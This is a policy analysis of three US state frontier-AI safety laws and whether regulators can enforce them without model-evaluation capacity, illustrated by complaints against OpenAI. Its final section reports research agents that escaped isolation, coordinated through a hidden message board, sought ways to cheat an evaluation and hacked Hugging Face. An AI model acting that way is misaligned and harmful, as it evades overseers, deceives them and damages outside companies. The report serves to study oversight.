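# Can state regulators enforce frontier AI safety laws without technical evaluation capacity?

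## The three state laws and who enforces them

Frontier AI safety laws require companies that develop the largest general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the government. Three American states have enacted one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. The three laws share so much wording that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as having one "core regulatory template".

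The attorney general brings the lawsuits under all three state laws. Developers send their reports to the state's emergency-management agency in California and Illinois, and to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS) in New York. These bodies have few or no people who can carry out a model evaluation, which is a technical test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. How much that matters depends on what the statutes require, since an official can show that a company missed a filing deadline without testing its model.

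### From SB 1047 to the present laws

California first tried to pass a stricter law. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener took through the legislature in 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release. According to a later committee analysis by the California State Assembly, a new state Board of Frontier Models would have provided oversight. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

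Two provisions of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required technical judgment. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", and would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. Someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, though the bill did provide for an auditor and a board to examine the question.

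Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a rule aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

The following June a group of academics and policy experts, including Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report took no side on any particular bill. It offered principles that legislators could draw on, which it summarized as "trust but verify", meaning that policy should leave room for innovation but include strategies to reduce the material risks.

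Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of that advice. The statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), credit the working group with "sound principles" and single out whistleblower protections, public information-sharing and incident reporting as tools of oversight. The whole law can be read as an attempt to follow the report's slogan. Developers are trusted to write their own safety rules, and verification comes through publication, reports to the state and legal protection for employees who speak up. SB 53 has no yearly auditor and no board, so verification depends on whoever reads the documents.

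Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, even though it too selects its targets by computing power. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill had become weaker after the technology industry lobbied. In mid-2025, the California and New York bills would both have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law in each state sends them to a different agency.

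New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one close to California's. Maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The original version also let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final version instead made the DFS office the overseer and the recipient of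 developers' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The law requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the provision that sets it apart. SB 1047, which never became law, had included a different form of this requirement.

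In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the event and that Wiener called this omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

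### Which models and companies the laws cover

All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

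Outsiders would struggle to check whether a model meets the threshold, because only the developer knows at first hand how much computing a training run used. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. AGORA's text of SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, and to aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The threshold also excludes any model that reaches dangerous capabilities with less computing, so most of the duties don't apply to such a model.

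Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
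- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Even at that scale, the definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm that a combination of software caused without a material contribution from the model. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. Small-scale fraud, biased decisions and harm to individual chatbot users are left to other laws.

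### What a developer has to do

The central duty of a large frontier developer is to write a safety framework, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. The developer must publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the dangers of using a model inside the company before release. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

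The legislators don't specify what the thresholds should be or which safeguards suffice, so officials must measure each company against its own framework. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a reasonable case for the design, but it leaves the state with very little to enforce when a developer promises to use its judgment instead of committing to precise tests on precise dates. New York's requirement is slightly stronger than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the final RAISE Act, the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. It is unclear how much weight a court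 will give that difference in wording.

The second duty is to publish a transparency report by the day a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report contains mostly routine information: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps they took under the framework. They may put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. In Illinois, the summaries must also be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

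Developers must report some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send the receiving agency a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. All frontier developers, not only large ones, must also report critical safety incidents, which the laws define narrowly. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. In all three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

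Under the last common duty, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Both rules excuse statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a false statement does not by itself prove a violation.

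Companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not explicitly give the state a right to read that version, and none of the three statutes explicitly entitles an agency to test a model itself. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so the people who read them for the state are almost their only outside readers.

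### Who receives, who sues and who makes the rules

In California, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It must set up a channel for incident reports from developers and the public, and it must review what developers send. SB 53 does not specify what a review involves. Cal OES may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 1, 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary each year. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, through a civil lawsuit.

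So California has put the information in one office and the power to act on it in another. New York has the same split, but its DFS office "shall consider" sending reports to the attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely avoids the problem by requiring developers to report incidents to the attorney general as well as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

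The grounds for a lawsuit are nearly identical in all three states. An attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. In Illinois, failing to have the audit done is also grounds for a penalty. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. New York and Illinois cap it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. None of the statutes defines what counts as one violation, so the total penalty may depend on whether a court treats ten missed tests, for example, as one violation or ten.

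The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but none of the three laws sets a fine if it doesn't. New York and Illinois also explicitly rule out private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty.

New York's DFS office has by far the widest power to make rules. It may adopt any regulations it needs to implement the act, and may consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. If it found developers' filings too vague to use, it could in principle demand better ones. Cal OES can make regulations only to designate federal rules that a developer may follow in place of California's incident reporting.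 The Illinois agency prescribes forms and can recognize federal equivalents that include independent audits, but the state's act gives it no general power to make rules.

New York and Illinois also keep a register. Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact persons, every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Unusually, the agency itself can impose a penalty, after notice and a hearing, of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. The same sections require large frontier developers to pay the cost of administering the law in proportionate shares, so the money to hire specialists need not come from the general budget. SB 53 has no comparable charge.

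| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; final form March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Receiving agency | Cal OES | Office within DFS | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
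| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for certain employees | None in the act | Yes, for certain employees |
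| Rulemaking | Only to designate federal equivalents | Broad | No general power |
| Funding | No charge on developers | Large developers share the cost | Large developers share the cost |

California's entry for audits may expand. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills, which set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, as MLex reported in *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

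### When the Illinois duties begin

Lawyers' summaries of the Illinois act can leave a reader unsure whether its duties start in 2027 or 2028. Levi and colleagues give January 1, 2027 as the date on which it takes effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* agrees but adds that certain obligations, the audit among them, wait until January 1, 2028. (The two firms also differ by a day on when Pritzker signed.)

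The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two duties start later. Large frontier developers must have and follow a published framework from January 1, 2028. They must also retain an auditor each year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Developers' other duties all begin on January 1, 2027. The act states that date expressly for the disclosure statements and their fees. It sets no separate date for the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use, the 72-hour incident reports, the ban on misleading statements or the whistleblower protections, so they take effect with the act.

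The penalty for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" also takes effect in 2027, a year before Illinois requires any developer to have such a framework. A large developer subject to SB 53 will already have published one for California. The more natural reading is that the penalty can't apply until Illinois requires a framework, though an ambitious attorney general might argue that it covers the California framework immediately. If the more natural reading holds, Illinois officials will have incident reports and companies' own summaries in the first year, but no auditor's report to compare them with.

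## What a regulator has to prove, and what skill each proof takes

The case for doubting that states can enforce these laws has four premises:

1. To enforce a law, officials must detect violations and prove them.
2. For the duties that matter most, this takes technical evaluation of AI models.
3. The states lack the capacity for such evaluation.
4. Nobody else can supply it in a form that the states can rely on.

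If all four are true, the most important duties are unenforceable. Few people would dispute that enforcement takes proof, although cautious companies may obey a law without being sued. States almost certainly have too few evaluators at present. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint that the field still lacks the necessary evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and certified assessors. Until those exist, states can't easily hire outside evaluators to fill the gap.

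But this matters little if officials can prove the important violations without evaluating a model. Whether they can do so depends on what the statutes make unlawful and on what "technical evaluation capacity" means.

### Three levels of capacity

The most demanding level is running evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the coding model's hacking ability in 15 simulated network scenarios, with 16 attempts at each. Expert testers also spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat or evade a single safeguard. A state that wanted to repeat this work would need engineers and computing power. It would also need the company's cooperation, because some of the relevant versions of a model never go on sale.

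Judging other people's evaluations takes fewer staff and almost no computing power, but the reader has to know what a given test can show. OpenAI explains in the same card that its capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hacks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, leave out skills that a real campaign would require. It adds that a model could pass all three of its hacking tests and still fall short of the danger threshold. Any careful reader can catch some mistakes. For example, OpenAI credits one earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with solving a scenario called Leaked Token in the card's prose, but credits another, GPT-5.2-Codex, in the results table. That mistake is harmless, and it is much harder to decide how far success in a simulated network predicts success against a well-defended real one. A witness who had never worked with such tests could not defend a judgment on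 that question for long under cross-examination.

The least demanding level is knowing which expert to hire. Attorneys general do this routinely in cases about medicines or pollution, without chemists on staff. The lawyer has to frame a question that an expert can answer and distinguish a specialist in model evaluation from a general AI consultant. One or two well-informed people might be enough for a whole office.

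A state that can't run evaluations may therefore still be able to enforce its law if it can prove the violation at either of the lower levels.

### Five possible violations

| Possible violation | What the state has to show | Skill the proof takes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | The developer did not publish or send it, or left out a required subject | Reading |
| Late report | When the developer learned of the incident and when it reported | Ordinary investigation, unless the developer denies that the event was reportable |
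| Departure from the developer's own framework | What the framework promised and what the developer did | Reading and internal records if the promise is precise; judging evaluations if it depends on what a model can do |
| False or misleading statement | What the developer said, what it knew, and whether the statement was reasonable | Internal records and testimony, often with a hired expert |
| Inadequate safeguards | None of the three laws makes this a violation in itself | Judging evaluations at least, and perhaps running them |

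A missing document is the simplest violation to prove. An official can open a company's website and check whether its framework covers the ten subjects on the statutory list. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) penalizes a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so the attorney general can act whether a framework skips a subject or is missing altogether. To check whether a developer has submitted its confidential summaries about internal use, the receiving agency only has to look at its own files. California lets the developer specify its own reasonable schedule for these summaries, while New York's office has to agree to any departure from the three-month rule.

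Even here a technical dispute is possible. Under SB 53, a developer must issue a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but the developer decides which modifications are substantial and explains in its framework how it does so. If a company retrained a model heavily and called the result a minor update, the state might have to argue about how much the model had changed.

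To prove that a company reported an incident late, a regulator mostly has to establish who knew about it and when, which it can do with messages, system logs and testimony. It is harder to settle whether the event met the statutory definition of an incident.

To prove that a company made a false statement, investigators compare its public statements with what its staff wrote in private, as they would in any fraud case. If engineers recorded that a model failed a test and the company announced that it passed, investigators don't need to rerun the test. They need an expert when the company reported its tests honestly but drew too optimistic a conclusion from them.

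Most people would want a safety law to prevent inadequate safeguards, but none of the three laws prohibits them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model, but sets no standard that the mitigations must meet. The legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings carry no penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, points out that SB 53 would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identified in a model already in use.

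New York came closer with the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed, which, according to the same group, required reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final bill from the New York State Senate repealed those requirements. It still requires detailed descriptions, so New York could penalize a thin description of a safeguard more easily than a poor safeguard. In Illinois, the yearly audit tests whether a developer has complied with its own framework, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audit does not cover a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards.

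A state has one indirect way to hold a company to an acceptable level of risk. If the company promises in its framework to keep risk at that level, doing so becomes part of complying with the framework, and the state can enforce the promise. How much the state could achieve this way depends on how the promise is worded, as two complaints against OpenAI in 2026 show.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

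OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release violated the law.

The dispute concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks. The new model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at this level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before it released the model.

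OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards when used inside the company. It explained that it had meant the safeguards are necessary only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework.

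Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

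An official could settle much of this by reading. OpenAI states in the card that it treated the model as High. It also describes its after-the-fact monitoring of how its own staff used the model, and concedes that this would not be adequate for the formal report its framework uses to justify safeguards. The official could compare the framework's text with the explanation in the card and see that the explanation came with the release, not before it. If a court accepted the Midas Project's interpretation, most of the remaining evidence would come from OpenAI's own publication, and the state would not have to test anything.

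Lawyers are also well equipped to argue about which interpretation is right. They might cite SB 53's instruction that courts construe the act liberally, although that applies to the statute and not necessarily to a company's framework. OpenAI's concession could help either side. It admitted that a reader could take the words as the Midas Project did, but a company that followed one reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous rule is a less attractive target than one that ignored a clear rule.

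If OpenAI's interpretation prevailed, the state would need technical evidence that the model had long-range autonomy. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

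OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust evaluation or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. This is awkward for OpenAI, whose defense rests on the model lacking an ability that the company could not measure well, but it would be just as awkward for the state. Even a well-staffed state laboratory could not have proved in February 2026 that the model had crossed a threshold, because there was no agreed threshold to test against. An expert witness could have addressed the narrower question of whether OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable given the substitutes it used, which only takes someone who can judge evaluations.

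The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

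### The complaint over the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI expressly identifies it as its framework under SB 53, so there is no doubt about which document binds the company. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these it describes three tiers of increasing capability.

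The second complaint followed in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. It said OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers in the system cards for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and that none of the cards had sections for the four categories. The group's most serious allegation was that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control, two months after its own models had escaped a test environment.

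OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It also said the newer document explains how these practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

An official can confirm in an afternoon that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but it is less clear that their absence breaks a promise. Forlini describes the framework as committing OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a tier in each. The framework's wording is looser. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It lists no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". It also calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those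 for AI that improves itself. OpenAI never states outright in the framework that it will publish a tier for every model.

The missing label may not matter much for cyber offense. The framework's second tier describes a model that removes bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations" by automating either attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card defines High in almost the same words, so a reader who knows a model's rating under one document can probably work out its rating under the other.

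Loss of control is a stronger basis for a case, and the best argument doesn't depend on the tiers. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires its transparency report to summarize any such assessment. So the attorney general could ask OpenAI whether it had assessed Astra for loss of control. If it had, the report should have included a summary. If it hadn't, OpenAI would have to explain why it didn't follow its framework.

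OpenAI might argue that it had assessed part of the category under another name, because the Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which the newer framework lists among the causes of loss of control. It could also point to the mandatory "alignment-evaluation gate" that it says Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. Any written results from that gate would be an obvious thing to request. A lawyer would then need technical help to decide whether the tests behind them amounted to an assessment of loss of control, but could pursue the rest of the case with document requests and interviews.

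SB 53 caps the penalty at $3 million if a court counts one violation for each release. The complaint may matter more as an example of how breaches are detected. In both cases an outside group found the alleged breach from public documents. Reading those documents would not have revealed a breach if OpenAI had published a tier for every category but gotten the tiers wrong.

### How wording, amendments and good faith limit the law

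Many phrases in OpenAI's framework would be difficult to enforce. The company applies "appropriate" mitigations, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It would not break that last commitment by consulting no one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes very similar wording as an example of a commitment that auditors cannot meaningfully check, and an attorney general would have the same difficulty.

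The most important sentence in OpenAI's framework says that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further measures sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so to prove a breach, the state would probably have to show that the company's own process had found the risk unacceptable, or that the company had skipped the process. Internal records could prove either. An outside expert's opinion that the risk was too high would not be enough by itself.

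Other promises in the same document are specific. OpenAI commits to documenting its justification for accepting a model's risk, so a written justification should exist for each model the framework covers. It also says it encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, and runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited connections to the outside. An ordinary cybersecurity investigator could check those security claims against logs and settings without knowing how to evaluate models.

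This gives developers a poor incentive to write vaguely, because precise promises are easier for the state to enforce and so carry more risk of penalties. SB 53 does little to reward precision. Public criticism may push developers to be more precise, and New York's demand for detail could help if the courts or the DFS office take it seriously.

A developer can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve the change, and SB 53 sets no standard for judging the justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety.

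That is right about future conduct, but an amendment doesn't obviously excuse a breach that has already happened. OpenAI promised to clarify its Preparedness Framework later, but the earlier text was still in place on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The 30-day period also creates a problem because it starts when the framework changes. A company could change its framework internally, release a model under the new rules and publish them weeks later. Until then, outsiders would see an apparent violation. The state would need dated internal records to find out which version had applied, and whether the company had really adopted it before the release.

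The good-faith defense protects only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so a sincere but careless statement can still be a violation. The defense does not cover a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate ground for a penalty in California.

If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed that its framework did not require the extra safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, it would have a good defense to the charge that it misled the public about its compliance. That belief would not defeat the charge that it failed to comply, which depends on what the framework required. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation. When a breach is clear and there is no evidence of dishonesty, an attorney general would do better to sue over the breach.

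### Standards or disclosure

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that an OpenAI violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company only has to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it, and it can change the plan as it goes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the fuller case against SB 53 in arguing that Congress should not copy it. Its first objection is that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and may reach only "fairly egregious cases". An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but according to the California State Assembly, legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

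The group's other objection is that the law contains no standards. It claims that a large company could lawfully declare that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. This is probably overstated, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a declaration that a company has no protocols would arguably not meet that definition. Very weak protocols might meet it, though, so a milder version of the objection still holds.

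Defenders of SB 53 reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents it as a flexible law that generates evidence, under which companies fill in the requirements as they establish best practices and then have to follow what they have written. (Singer was a lead writer of the California report that the law draws on.) The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior, and that disclosure will give legislators the information to write better rules later.

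The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports this defense. If California had set a legal limit on long-range autonomy in 2025, it would have applied to something OpenAI still could not measure reliably the following February. The defense is weaker where good practice is well established. Companies have protected valuable data from theft for decades, and OpenAI's framework cites recognized international standards for information security. California could have required a minimum level of protection for model weights without waiting for the science of model evaluation to mature.

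The Reason Foundation worries that the regular summaries about internal use could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless Cal OES analyzes them and shares what it learns. Cal OES can receive the summaries without technical staff, but it would need people who can judge evaluations to notice that a summary describes a serious risk or that a company has based a reassuring conclusion on a weak test.

Stronger standards would increase that need. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urges other states to set substantive requirements for safety frameworks. A state that did so could penalize a company for an inadequate framework, which none of the three can easily do now. But the state would have to prove in court that the framework was inadequate, against a company with far more expertise in its own models, and document requests alone would seldom provide enough evidence.

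## Who decides that a safety incident must be reported

Messages and logs can prove that a developer reported an incident late, but only if the developer had to report it. That depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in all three states (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The developer applies this definition first, and officials may never hear of an event that the developer decides is not reportable.

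### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the text, covers four kinds of event:

- **Model theft or tampering:** someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
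- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The injury requirements exclude many incidents. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The developer would have to report it only after it led to an injury, which might happen months later and in a place where nobody connected it to the theft. Loss of control also counts only if it causes an injury, however minor, so a developer could lose control of a model completely and not have to report it under that heading if nobody was hurt. The statute doesn't define "loss of control."

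The catastrophe category most naturally applies only when harm reaches the statutory threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Arnold and Llerena object that if a law requires reports only after massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little that it would not already know.

Even the 24-hour rule for emergencies depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, because it covers an immediate danger to someone's life or safety only when the danger comes from such an incident. A model that has escaped control and seems likely to hurt someone tomorrow has not yet caused an injury, so the rule does not clearly apply unless the model also deceived its developer.

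Deception is therefore the only category that can give the state a warning before anyone is harmed. The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately test whether their models will deceive them, and they might test less if they had to report every positive result to the government. But the state must also establish every other element, and experts could argue at length over each one.

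### The developer classifies the event first

In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Staff at the company have to notice the event and conclude that it meets the definition. The state's reporting form must have a place for "the reasons the incident qualifies", so a developer that thinks an event does not qualify has nothing to enter there. The law's reporting section does not require the developer to record that decision or tell anyone about it.

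There are two partial checks. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, so the attorney general could ask whether the company followed its own procedure. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but Cal OES does not have to review these reports. A company under attack by an AI agent could use the portal, but might not know whose agent it was.

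The people who first see evidence of an incident may not be thinking about the law. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, 2026, which responders traced to AI agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. That was an engineering decision, and an event could easily pass through several such decisions without reaching a lawyer who knows the reporting rules.

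### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a problem that began about two months earlier. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, which work through a task on their own, and meant to keep most of these agents isolated from one another and the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note for others on a shared internal service on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May.

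By July 4 the agents had used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

The evaluation that followed measured how well models can hack, so OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks rebuilt the message board on July 8 and looked for ways to cheat. On July 9 they broke into an application owned by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and over the next few days they got deep into Hugging Face's systems.

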